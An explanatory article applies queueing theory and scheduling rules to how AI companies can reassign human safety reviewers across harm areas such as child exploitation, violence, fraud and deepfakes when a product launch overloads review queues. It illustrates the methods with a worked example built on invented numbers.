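# Reassigning safety reviewers across harm areas when a launch overloads them

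## How safety review works and what a launch does to it

Safety review means deciding whether someone's use of an online product broke the product's rules, and what the company should do about it. At companies that run AI chatbots and image or video generators, software sorts cases first, and people judge the ones it cannot settle. These reviewers tend to specialise by category of abuse, or *harm area*. Someone who reviews payment scams may have no training in judging suspected child sexual exploitation, and companies usually keep the two in separate queues under separate policies.

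A product launch can upset this arrangement within days. When a company releases a new video generator, for example, reports of one kind of abuse can multiply while the number of trained reviewers stays the same. The safety team can move reviewers over from other harm areas, but cases there then wait longer, and some of those cases involve people in danger. Hospitals and call centres have faced versions of this problem for decades, and queueing theory, a branch of mathematics, deals with it directly.

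### From flag to decision

Safety reviewers work on *cases*, each of which is a flagged conversation, image, video or account waiting for a human decision. A case can start with automated detection or with a report from a user or an outside body. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several detection tools: classifiers (models that score content for likely violations), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states the aim of reviewing reports "as quickly as possible" but gives no deadline.

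Many detections never become cases because the typical response to problematic content is an automatic warning or a blocked reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The rest go to a person, who reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI says this wider reading is needed because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. For example, a question about explosives may come from a novelist.

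The reviewer can then dismiss the case, lower its priority, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. A violation may lead to a warning, a limit on sharing or an account ban, which can extend to the user's other accounts. Cases that point to serious real-world harm go to a smaller group of investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

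One case shows how much that last step can matter. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described it in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The user later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the same account. About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. If a planner budgets fifteen minutes for a violence case, that figure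 is an average, and a few cases will take many times that.

For child sexual abuse material, the outside authority is usually the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced another 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a child or similar matters. A conversation that may be grooming requires much more interpretation than a hash match.

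The user may appeal, which creates more work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. Not all of these bans concern abuse, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists signing up from an unsupported country as a ground. There were about 63,000 bans a day. Reading them at one minute each would take more than a thousand hours a day, so software presumably decides most of them. There were about 2,200 appeals a day, and any that need a person compete with new cases for reviewers' limited time.

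### Why a chatbot's queue differs from a social network's

On social media, harm mostly grows with views. In 2024, Meta said it prioritizes content for human review on Facebook, Instagram and its other services by how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely it is to break the rules. The speed of sharing gives a team a live signal of how much harm a delay would cause, so a post that nobody is sharing can usually wait behind one that is spreading fast.

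A chatbot conversation usually has only one user, so when somebody plans an attack or writes about suicide, reviewers have no view count to show how urgent the case is. The harm depends on what that person does next, and a correct decision may come too late. A social network can stop a post from spreading by taking it down, but an AI company cannot take back an answer the user has already read. It can close the account, notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress, or call the police.

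Image and video generators fall somewhere in between. A sexual deepfake (a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person) starts as one user's private output and does most of its damage once it circulates, often on sites where the generator's maker cannot count the views. OpenAI's Sora app combines a video generator with a social feed, so it has both problems.

Reviewing a conversation also takes longer than reviewing a post, since a single message may look harmless when the pattern across a long exchange does not. The material is private, which limits who may read it. Platforms staff review with outside vendors, temporary contractors and their own specialists. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes that an off-site vendor may be able to judge a reported message but lack the access to investigate a suspected child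 sex offender's inbox. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a plan to restrict access further by fully automating detection and sending only serious misuse and critical risks to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

That is good for privacy, but it also leaves an overloaded team with few people to borrow. OpenAI has other people reading chats, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, but they read them to improve the models, which is a different job from judging abuse.

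### Measuring a queue

Five quantities describe the state of a review team. The *arrival rate* is the number of new cases entering a queue per unit of time. The *service rate* is the number of cases one reviewer finishes per hour, so a reviewer who needs three minutes per case has a service rate of 20. *Utilisation* is the hours of work arriving divided by the reviewer hours available. The *backlog* is the unreviewed cases in a queue, and *turnaround time* is the time from when a case enters the queue to its decision. Counting a backlog in hours as well as in cases is useful because 400 cases that take fifteen minutes each are twice as much work as 1,000 cases that take three.

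Arrival rates depend on what a company looks for as well as on what its users do. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. When a company doesn't search for a harm, the queue for it can be empty while the harm continues. If a team makes its detection software more sensitive, more cases arrive the next morning even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

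By Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If a fraud queue takes in 1,200 cases a day and holds 600 on average, the average wait is 600 / 1,200, or half a day. A team can therefore calculate the average wait without timing individual cases. Little and Graves (2008) stress in *Little's Law* that the result requires few assumptions. It holds for any number of servers and any order of service, however arrivals and service times vary.

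Little's law requires a steady state, with no lasting drift in arrivals or in the pace of work, and a launch breaks that condition. But as Little and Graves explain, the law is also exact over any period that starts and ends with an empty system, however uneven the traffic in between. A team can therefore apply it to a whole surge after the last case has cleared, but a reading taken on the fourth day will be misleading.

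As utilisation rises, waits grow slowly at first and then very steeply. The simplest queuing model shows why, and Wu (2026) works through it in *Queuing models*, a set of MIT lecture slides. In this model, one reviewer serves one queue. Cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each takes a random time to review, with an average service rate μ. Utilisation, ρ, is λ/μ. In the long run, the number of cases present must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n, so the probability of finding n + 1 cases is ρ times the probability of finding n. The probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of finding no cases is 1 − ρ. The average number of cases present, including the one under review, is then ρ/(1 − ρ).

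The average number of cases waiting or under review is one at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The average turnaround time in this model is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the rate at which the reviewer can finish cases and λ is the rate at which they arrive. For a reviewer who can finish 20 cases an hour, it is six minutes at 50% utilisation, half an hour at 90%, an hour at 95% and five hours at 99%.

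Queues form below 100% utilisation because cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If cases came at even intervals and each took the same time, no queue would form until utilisation reached 100%. Real cases come in clusters, and reviewers can clear a cluster only in their spare time. A reviewer at 90% utilisation has six spare minutes in every hour and one at 95% has three, so the same cluster takes about twice as long to clear. When many reviewers share one queue, waits stay short up to a higher utilisation than they do for a single reviewer, then rise more sharply. At 100% utilisation and above, the model has no long-run average wait, because the queue keeps growing for as long as utilisation stays that high.

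### A worked example

A fictional AI company has 60 reviewers who each do six productive hours of review a day, or 360 hours a day in total. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that a reader can check the sums by hand.

| Harm area | Cases per day | Minutes per case | Hours per day | Hours per day during the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 300 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Violence and self-harm | 400 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
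| Fraud | 1,200 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 300 |
| Total | 2,900 | | 310 | 560 |

On a normal day, the team has 360 hours of capacity and receives 310 hours of work, so it keeps up at 86% utilisation. Then the company launches a new video generator, and deepfake cases rise from 1,000 to 6,000 a day for ten days. The team now receives 560 hours of work a day, while its capacity stays at 360. This is *overload*, which means that more work arrives than reviewers have hours to do.

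A jump like that can happen even when engineers are careful. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes testing the video generator's filters on thousands of adversarial prompts. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe outputs, which still lets through about 1,600 of every 100,000. When a launch increases the number of attempts, the number of unsafe outputs that get through rises in proportion.

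The company has to decide which cases its reviewers read first, because 200 hours of work are left over every day and some cases will wait under any rule. Taking cases in order of arrival is also a choice, and it puts a threat of violence behind every deepfake that arrived before it.

The company must also decide whom to move. Keeping up with every deepfake would take 300 hours, or 50 of the 60 reviewers. The remaining ten could only just cover child sexual exploitation, leaving nobody for violence, self-harm or fraud. If the company instead protects its three older queues in full, 100 hours remain for deepfakes, enough for 2,000 of the 6,000 that arrive each day. Every reassignment trades some of these losses for others. These estimates are optimistic, because they assume that any reviewer can work on any harm area at full speed and with the necessary access.

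Hiring 34 more reviewers could in theory close the gap of 200 hours a day. Such *surge staff*, booked ahead or called in at short notice for a peak, would need training before their first day. The peak lasts only ten days, while typical contracts for in-house contractors run for six or twelve months, according to TSPA. A company that books too many reviewers pays people who have nothing to do, but if it waits to see how bad the launch is, the new reviewers may arrive after the worst has passed.

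The company can also slow the launch. OpenAI first opened Sora 2 through limited invitations and blocked uploads of images showing photorealistic people. In the example, the team has 50 spare hours a day, enough for 1,000 extra deepfake cases, and the full launch brings 5,000. If cases rise in proportion to users, admitting a fifth of the planned users would bring utilisation to 100%, where waits grow without limit. Admitting a tenth would add 25 hours of work a day and bring utilisation to 93%.

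## What theory says about which cases to review first

During its launch, the fictional company leaves 200 hours of work undone every day, so it must choose which cases to review first. Queueing theorists usually use an *index rule*, which gives each case or queue a score and sends reviewers to the highest score first. The alternative is to fix in advance how many reviewers each queue gets. Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2010), in *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, point out that planners must then know precisely how many cases will arrive, and that reviewers with an empty queue cannot help elsewhere. An index rule needs no such forecast, and a reviewer who finishes a case takes the next one from the highest-scoring queue that has work.

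### Harm stopped per hour of review

The simplest index multiplies the service rate, μ, by the *delay cost*, c, which is the harm for each hour a case waits. The product is the hourly harm that one hour of review ends. Atar and colleagues trace this cμ rule to W. E. Smith, who proposed it in 1956 for a known list of jobs, and to D. R. Cox and Walter L. Smith, who showed in 1961 that it minimises the harm from waiting when jobs arrive at random.

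Swapping two cases shows why the rule works. Suppose a deepfake that does 5 units of harm an hour and a fraud case that does 3 are waiting for the same reviewer. If the reviewer takes the deepfake first, the fraud case waits three more minutes and does 0.15 units of harm in that time. If the reviewer takes the fraud case first, the deepfake waits five more minutes and does 0.42. In general, taking case A before case B adds c<sub>B</sub>/μ<sub>A</sub> units of harm, and the reverse order adds c<sub>A</sub>/μ<sub>B</sub>, so A should go first whenever its cμ is higher. Any schedule that breaks this order contains two neighbouring cases that the team could swap to reduce harm.

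The table applies the rule to the launch. The delay costs are invented, and their units don't matter because only the ratios between them affect the ranking.

| Harm area | Delay cost (c) | Cases per hour (μ) | cμ | Hours needed per day | Hours received per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 24 | 5 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Violence and self-harm | 40 | 4 | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| Fraud | 3 | 12 | 36 | 100 | 0 |
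| Sexual deepfakes | 5 | 20 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

Deepfakes score almost as high as child sexual exploitation. Each deepfake does only about a fifth as much harm per hour, but a reviewer clears four times as many in the same time. Violence and child sexual exploitation take the first 160 reviewer hours each day, deepfakes take the other 200, and fraud gets none. The fraud and deepfake backlogs each grow by 100 hours of review a day, or 1,200 fraud cases and 2,000 deepfakes.

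Fraud matches deepfakes in priority only when its delay cost reaches about 8.3 units an hour, nearly three times the figure in the table. Raising the delay cost from 8.2 to 8.4 would take fraud from getting no review time to getting all it needs. A team that is unsure whether the delay cost is 8 or 9 is therefore unsure where to assign 100 hours of work a day.

### When harm grows with waiting

The cμ rule counts every hour of waiting as equally harmful, which is doubtful when a fraudster can still use an account to find new victims each day. Van Mieghem (1995), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, let the harm from each further hour rise as a case waits. His generalised cμ rule replaces c with the marginal delay cost, which is the harm that one more hour would add. The score is C′(a)μ, where C is the total harm as a function of waiting time, C′ is its slope, and a is the age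 of the oldest case in the queue, which a team can read off a screen.

Suppose the delay cost of a fraud case starts at 3 and rises by 0.1 with every hour of waiting, while a deepfake's stays at 5. A fraud case's score matches a deepfake's after about 53 hours. From then on, reviewers take fraud cases as they reach that age, and the fraud backlog levels off at roughly 2,700 cases. Fraud now uses its full 100 hours a day, so deepfakes absorb the whole shortfall and get 100 hours instead of 200. If the delay cost of deepfakes also rose with age, reviewers would alternate between the two queues to keep the scores equal.

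Mandelbaum and Stolyar extended the rule in 2004 to teams whose members have different skills. Their version replaces the average μ with each reviewer's own speed, so two reviewers who finish at the same moment may take cases from different queues. With the constant costs in the table, a fraud specialist who stays on fraud scores 36. Moving that person to deepfakes is better only if they can decide more than 7.2 deepfake cases an hour, since 5 × 7.2 is also 36. A practised deepfake reviewer decides 20 an hour. The formula leaves out any loss from switching, which would raise the 7.2 threshold.

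These results hold in *heavy traffic*, meaning utilisation close to 100%. At lower utilisation a team can do better, according to *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited*. Van Mieghem's original proof was also incomplete. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) found that it stated without proof that the scores of the different queues converge, and supplied the proof for a single reviewer, provided that costs curve upwards strongly enough. The launch is a more practical worry for the fictional company because it pushes utilisation to 156%, far outside heavy traffic. At that level most of the extra work will never reach a reviewer while it still matters, so a rule for overload has to account for what happens to that work.

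### When cases expire

Review can come too late to prevent further harm, for example after a deepfake has reached everyone it is going to reach or a stolen payment has cleared. The *expiry rate*, θ, is the rate at which waiting cases reach this point. Call-centre researchers use the same quantity for callers who hang up. At an expiry rate of 0.2 per hour, an unreviewed case expires after five hours on average.

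Atar and colleagues derived a rule for assigning reviewers during an overload. Suppose λ cases arrive in a queue each hour, and reviewers spend z hours on it in that time, finishing μ cases per hour of review. If q cases are waiting, θq of them expire each hour. Once the queue length is steady, the cases that reviewers don't finish must expire, so θq = λ − μz, which gives q = (λ − μz)/θ. One more hour of review each hour therefore shortens the queue by μ/θ cases. If each waiting case does c units of harm an hour, this prevents cμ/θ units of harm an hour. The team should fully staff the queue with the highest cμ/θ first, then the next highest, until it runs out of reviewers.

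| Harm area | Expiry rate (θ) | Average hours to expiry | Harm left in a new case (c/θ) | cμ/θ | Hours received per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.01 | 100 | 2,400 | 12,000 | 60 |
| Violence and self-harm | 0.05 | 20 | 800 | 3,200 | 100 |
| Fraud | 0.02 | 50 | 150 | 1,800 | 100 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 500 | 100 |

The launch queue drops from third place to last. The fraud queue is fully staffed, and the entire shortfall of 200 reviewer hours, or 4,000 cases a day, is in the deepfake queue.

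The cμ rule ranks cases by the harm that a review stops per hour, so a deepfake, at 5, comes before a fraud case, at 3. The cμ/θ rule ranks them by all the harm they have left to do, which puts the fraud case first. It does 3 units an hour for fifty hours, while the deepfake does 5 units an hour for five. The cμ rule is the right one if reviewers will eventually get to the fraud case, because putting it off then adds only the harm done during the delay. If the case expires before they reach it, the team prevents none of that harm. The launch lasts ten days and the average fraud case expires in about two, so most neglected fraud cases would expire before the surge ended.

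With these invented numbers, 1,200 fraud cases and 2,000 deepfakes run their full course each day under the cμ rule, causing 180,000 and 50,000 units of harm respectively. Under the cμ/θ rule, 4,000 deepfakes run their full course and cause 100,000 units. Total daily harm falls by more than half, from 230,000 units to 100,000, with the same reviewers working the same hours.

The proof assumes a large team, constant delay costs, and a chance of expiry that doesn't depend on how long a case has waited. It also assumes overload, because a large team with hours to spare has almost no queue whatever order it follows. The rule can fail near 100% utilisation, where workload roughly matches capacity. *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) studies large teams in this situation and derives conditions under which, for two queues with equal service rates, the opposite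 order has a lower cost. The ranking a team used at the peak of a surge may therefore no longer be the best one as the surge fades. If every queue has the same expiry rate, cμ/θ gives the same order as cμ.

### What expiry leaves out

When a caller hangs up, the call centre has nothing more to do, but a deepfake may still need review after it stops spreading because the victim may want the image deleted and the person who made it banned. If the law requires the company to report a case, that duty remains after the harm ends. A team that tracks only the number of cases waiting could mistake cases that expired without review for cases that reviewers cleared, since the queue can shrink either way.

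Atar and colleagues partly fix this by charging a penalty, p, for every case that expires unreviewed. The score becomes (c + θp)μ/θ, which equals cμ/θ + pμ. In the example, a penalty of 65 on each expired deepfake case raises that queue's score from 500 to 1,800, equal to fraud's. A higher penalty puts deepfakes first, and fraud again gets nothing. A company that believes it owes each deepfake victim an answer should assign that obligation a number, because otherwise it counts for zero in the formula.

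Violence needs a penalty for a different reason. A threat can expire because the person calms down or because the attack takes place. If the attack takes place, almost all the harm comes at the end of the wait, so a rate of harm per hour of waiting describes it badly. A higher expiry rate also lowers cμ/θ, so without a penalty, a more imminent attack would rank lower. The penalty should be the harm of an attack multiplied by the chance that an expired case ended in one. In the example, an average penalty of 2,200 units per expired case would rank violence equally with child sexual exploitation if the latter had no penalty.

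### When nobody knows how bad a case will get

Unlike the cases so far, a newly posted video has no known cost curve, since it may get ten views or ten million. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) shows that both cμ and cμ/θ can perform poorly in this situation. Two of its four authors work at Meta, and the rules the team set out to beat are close to current practice. According to the paper, Meta has ranked posts by the probability of a violation multiplied by views in the latest period, which resembles cμ. Another method multiplies that probability by predicted remaining views, which resembles cμ/θ.

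Their example has one reviewer, who can handle one post per period. In each period, one text post and one video arrive. The text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, for a total of 10. The video does 3 units in its first period. Half the videos then do no more harm, and the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video is therefore worse than a new text post in both first-period harm (3 against 2) and expected total harm (15 against 10). Under either older rule, the reviewer reviews every new video and never reaches the text posts. But half of those reviews are wasted on videos that were about to stop doing harm, and the reviewer could have found out which ones by waiting one period.

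Gocmen and colleagues compare the decision to review a case to that of a skier who can rent equipment each day or buy it once, without knowing how many days of skiing lie ahead. Leaving a case in the queue is like renting, because the team accepts one more period of harm, and the harm may then stop on its own. Reviewing it is like buying, because it uses time the reviewer could have spent elsewhere. The researchers call the value of what that time would have achieved γ, and calculate it from the rate at which cases arrive, the review capacity and the ways in which cases tend to develop. γ rises when reviewers are scarcer.

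A case's score is its harm in the current period plus its expected harm afterwards. Future harm on any path counts for at most γ, because the team could still review the case next period by giving up another review worth γ. In the example γ is 10, the value of reviewing the text post that would lose its place. A new text post scores 10. A new video scores 3 plus half of 10, or 8. A video that has already gone viral scores 6 plus 10, or 16. The reviewer therefore takes viral videos first, then new text posts, then new videos. This reduces average harm from 10 units per period to 8. Each video does 3 units of harm while the reviewer waits, and half the text posts go unreviewed, each doing 10.

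Gocmen and colleagues prove that in a permanently overloaded system, this rule approaches the best possible one as the system's size, N, grows. Total harm grows in proportion to N, while the gap between the rule and the optimum grows only about as fast as √N. For a team of 60, this guarantee is too loose to be useful. The formula for the gap multiplies a constant of 1,930 by several other large terms, which puts the guaranteed limit far above any harm the model could produce, so the case for using the rule in practice rests on simulation.

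One test used daily view counts for 14,041 YouTube videos and gave each video a random probability of breaking the rules. A simplified score multiplied that probability by the sum of recent views and a capped prediction of future views. Reviewers could see between 1% and 20% of the videos. The score cut views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the two existing methods, and could match their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Part of the gain may come from easier prediction, because the cap stops a few extremely popular videos from dominating the forecast. The gain was weaker on synthetic data designed to resemble online advertisements.

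If the fictional company saved the same proportion, it would free 40 to 72 of its 360 daily hours, well short of the 200 more it needs. Even that is optimistic, because the model assumes steady arrivals and steady review capacity. A launch increases arrivals overnight, so a price calculated the week before would be too low. The model also needs cases to produce new information while they wait, and a private conversation may not, since it has no view count. If the conversation is about an attack, waiting another hour to find out could cause irreversible harm.

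### Which cases need a person at all

The rules so far cover only cases already in the queue, but an overloaded team can also change which cases the software sends there. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies that decision. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers.

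Lykouris and Weng object that a middling score does not always mean a human review is worth much. Suppose one type of post is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Software can only guess, and guessing loses 0.5 units per post on average. Suppose another type does 2 units of good nine times out of ten and 10 units of harm the tenth time. Its average is clearly good, so a threshold on the average would leave it up without review. Yet leaving it up loses 1 unit per post on average, twice as much as guessing on the borderline type. Conversations about violence roughly fit this second pattern, with rare disasters among mostly harmless cases.

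Fixed thresholds also don't account for how busy the reviewers are. Under the proposed rule, the software sends a case to a reviewer when the expected loss from deciding without one, added up over the case's lifetime, exceeds the congestion the case would cause. It estimates that congestion from the number of similar cases already waiting. During a launch, the threshold for deepfakes would rise automatically as their queue grew, and software would decide more of them. In simulations, the rule beat methods that ignored congestion, even ones that adjusted to changing arrivals and capacity. The model assumes that human reviewers are always right.

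As the bar for human review rises, some types of case can stop reaching people, and the classifier then gets no new human decisions on them to learn from. This is a serious problem after a launch, because the new product may create material that the classifier has never seen. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for types of case that the classifier still classifies with too much uncertainty. It holds one case at a time, and reviewers must take that case before any other.

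### When the software picks the wrong queue

Classifiers also put cases in the wrong queue. A scam report may contain a death threat, but if the software files it under fraud, a ranking based only on the labels gives it fraud's delay cost. Lee and colleagues correct for this by using the classifier's known error rates to calculate the mix of true categories in each queue, then averaging the delay costs and review times over that mix.

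Suppose 5% of the cases in the fraud queue are really about violence. The average delay cost rises from 3 to 4.85 and the average review time from 5 minutes to 5.5, so cμ rises from 36 to about 53. The fraud queue still comes last, and its cμ would match that of the deepfake queue only if about 26% of its cases were about violence.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real online comments, using classifiers that predicted whether each comment was toxic. One classifier was right 88% of the time overall but only 55% of the time on its worst category. Over 50,000 simulated runs, the corrected rule closed about 30% of the gap between the uncorrected rule and one with perfect knowledge of every comment. It also beat the best of 672 configurations of a reinforcement-learning system.

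Lee and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier can produce a worse queue. Among 500 versions of one model, those of similar accuracy differed by up to 15% to 20% in the cost of delay, and some less accurate versions did better than more accurate ones. The type of mistake matters because confusing two kinds of harmless comment delays nothing important. A company choosing between two classifiers before a launch should therefore compare the queues they would create as well as their accuracy scores. The correction relies on stable error rates and arrival rates, and the paper leaves sudden spikes and coordinated floods of toxic material for future work.

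### The queue at the bottom

A strict ranking abandons whole harm areas, which is the main objection to all these rules. Atar and colleagues write that their policy works by "effectively starving the lower service classes". In the example, the cμ rule leaves 1,200 fraud reports a day unread. Some cases will go unread under any rule, but a ranking concentrates them in as few queues as possible, and a team may have good reasons to spread them out.

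The lowest-priority queue may get worse the longer the team neglects it. In these models, cases arrive at the same rate whether or not anyone reviews them, but real fraudsters who notice that nobody is banning them may open more accounts and tell their friends. Modelling harm that rises with neglect captures some of this, and the best policy is then to review every queue sooner or later. *Dynamic Scheduling of Multiclass Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* (Long, Shimkin and colleagues, 2020) works out when that happens in overloaded queues whose cases expire. Priorities should shift with the state of the queues if each additional waiting case adds more harm than the one before and cases become no more likely to expire as they age. A fixed ranking is best if each additional case adds less harm and older cases are no less likely to expire than new ones. Leaving a queue unreviewed can therefore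 be the right decision, but a team should first check whether the thousandth unread case matters no more than the first.

A simpler remedy is a minimum share. The company could reserve 20 hours a day for fraud, enough to review 240 of the 1,200 cases. Whether this prevents more harm overall depends on the expiry rates. If the figures in the table are right, each hour moved from deepfakes to fraud prevents 1,800 units of harm instead of 500, so the 20 hours prevent an extra 26,000 units a day. If nothing expires, each of those hours stops 36 units of hourly harm instead of 100. A minimum share therefore helps protect a team against errors in its own estimates, which few teams should trust just after a launch.

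Long and colleagues describe a more careful version. The team calculates the best share of capacity for each queue, then sends each newly free reviewer to the queue furthest from its target. They prove that this is optimal in large systems for any pattern of costs and expiry. But the team must first solve a difficult optimisation problem whose inputs include arrival rates, which are hard to know during a launch. It is much easier to set a rough minimum number of reviewers for each queue and let them leave once the queue is empty.

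Random sampling takes even less reviewer time, but it mainly shows whether the fraud queue contains threats and protects very few people directly. If 5% of the queue concerns violence, about 60 such cases arrive every day. Reading 60 fraud cases chosen at random takes five and a half hours, or 1.5% of the team's capacity, and has a 95% chance of turning up at least one threat. On average it finds three of the day's 60 threats and leaves 57 unread. A strict ranking would never reveal that they were there. The closest equivalent in the theory is the small queue that Lykouris and Weng use to train their software, although it picks out uncertain types of case instead of sampling at random. Once a team knows that the fraud queue contains threats, running a second classifier to pull out the likely ones would get them to a reviewer sooner than moving the whole queue up the ranking.

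## What theory says about how backlogs grow and clear

An index rule decides which cases wait, but during an overload the total unfinished work grows no matter which cases go first. Queueing theorists often track that total with a *fluid model*, which treats work as a liquid running into a tank and draining out. The model ignores random variation. Each day the backlog changes by the hours of work that arrive minus the hours reviewers can supply, and it never falls below zero.

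At the fictional company, the backlog grows by 200 hours each day of the launch and reaches 2,000 hours after ten days. Under the cμ/θ rule, which fully staffs the three older queues, the whole backlog consists of 40,000 deepfake cases. Most have already done their harm by then, but the calculations below assume that the company must still decide every case. If cases arrive independently, random variation would shift the total by only a few dozen hours.

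### After the surge

The number of days needed to clear a backlog is the hours of work in it divided by the team's spare hours per day. If deepfake cases fall back to 1,000 a day, the team has 50 spare hours a day and clears 2,000 hours of work in 40 days. At 1,500 cases a day it has 25 spare hours and needs 80 days, and at 1,800 it has 10 spare hours and needs 200 days. At 2,000 it has no spare hours, so the backlog never clears.

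The level after the surge therefore matters as much as the peak. An extra 500 cases a day afterwards doubles the clearing time, as would a surge of 10,000 cases a day instead of 6,000. The later level is also easy to overlook, because 1,800 cases a day seems quiet after 6,000. With only ten spare hours, a 3% error in the forecast of total work would be enough to stop the backlog from shrinking.

### What a slower launch buys

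Suppose the company admits users more slowly, and deepfake cases peak at 3,000 a day instead of 6,000. The shortfall is then 50 hours a day, the backlog reaches 500 hours after ten days, and the team clears it in another ten. Halving the cases cuts the backlog by three quarters because the team can handle the first 2,000 cases a day either way. Total waiting time falls by nine tenths, from a million case-days to 100,000, because fewer cases wait and each waits less time.

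This assumes that a slower launch prevents cases, but it may only postpone them if the people kept out in the first week make the same deepfakes in the third. The full launch brings 50,000 cases above the normal level, which would take 25 days to arrive at 2,000 extra a day. The backlog would then peak at 1,250 hours and clear on day 50, the same day as under the fast launch. The total wait would still fall from a million case-days to 625,000, and the company would have more time to train surge staff or tighten the generator's filters, as OpenAI did with Sora 2.

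Queueing theorists call limits on arrivals *admission control*. Yom-Tov and Chan's *Balancing admission control, speedup, and waiting in service systems* weighs it against working faster and letting people wait. The paper notes that in a hospital, admission control can mean sending patients to places that offer slower or less suitable treatment. Patients who are turned away are still ill, but someone without access to a video generator may never make a deepfake. They may also make it with a competitor's generator, in which case the company's reviewers have less work but the victim is still harmed.

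### When waiting cases create more work

So far, this section has treated arrivals as independent of the backlog. In practice, someone who reports a deepfake and hears nothing may report it again, and other people who see the video may report it too. If each waiting case brings in 0.01 duplicate reports a day, and a duplicate takes as long to review as the original, a backlog of 2,000 hours creates 20 hours of new work every day. A team with ten hours a day left after reviewing new cases would then fall further behind, even though the surge is over.

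In the fluid equation, a backlog of B hours changes by 0.01B − s hours each day, where s is the team's daily spare hours. The tipping point, or *critical backlog*, is 100 times the daily spare hours, where the two terms are equal. A smaller backlog shrinks, and a larger one grows faster and faster. The table includes duplicates only from the day the surge ends, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Including them from the first day would raise the starting backlog from 2,000 hours to about 2,100.

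| Deepfake cases per day after the surge | Spare hours per day | Days to clear without duplicates | Critical backlog (hours) | Days to clear with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 5,000 | 51 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 80 | 2,500 | 161 |
| 1,800 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | Never |

Duplicates add 11 days in the first row and double the clearing time in the second. They also strengthen the argument for a slower launch. A surge of 3,000 cases a day leaves a backlog of 500 hours, which is below the critical level even with ten spare hours, and the team clears it in 69 days.

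Software engineers call this pattern a *metastable failure*. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes how a temporary trigger, such as a spike in workload, can push a system into a degraded state that outlasts the trigger. Brooker (2021) notes that a system stuck in this state may be facing no more load than it has handled before. A manager who only compares this week's new cases with last year's could therefore miss the problem.

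Huang (2022) lists ways out of such a failure: turn away some of the load, add capacity, or reduce the extra work that each delay generates. With ten spare hours a day and a backlog of 2,000 hours, five surge reviewers would add 30 hours a day and bring the backlog down to the critical 1,000 hours in about 41 days. They would have to stay slightly longer, because a backlog of exactly 1,000 hours would stop shrinking once they left. If the company waited 69 days before calling them in, the backlog would reach 3,000 hours, and the same five people would need 110 days to bring it down to 1,000.

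Software that matches new reports to open cases may require less reviewer time, since a reviewer could settle an original report and all its duplicates with one decision. The software should keep a count of the duplicates, because a sudden run of reports about one video may mean the video is spreading.

The rate of 0.01 is invented, and the real one probably differs between harm areas. Many people could report a deepfake in circulation, but there may be no one to report a private conversation about suicide. An unreviewed fraud account can also create work by finding new victims, who each file a first report.

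### People who come back after a decision

Appeals also return work to the team, but only after a reviewer has decided the case. *Erlang-R* (Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum, 2014) models this kind of return. After receiving service, a customer leaves with probability 1 − p or comes back after a delay with probability p, so the average customer needs 1/(1 − p) rounds of service. Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum built the model for emergency wards, where a doctor sees a patient, orders a test and sees the patient again. They distinguish these returns from repeat calls by people who never got through, so the model suits appeals better than duplicate reports.

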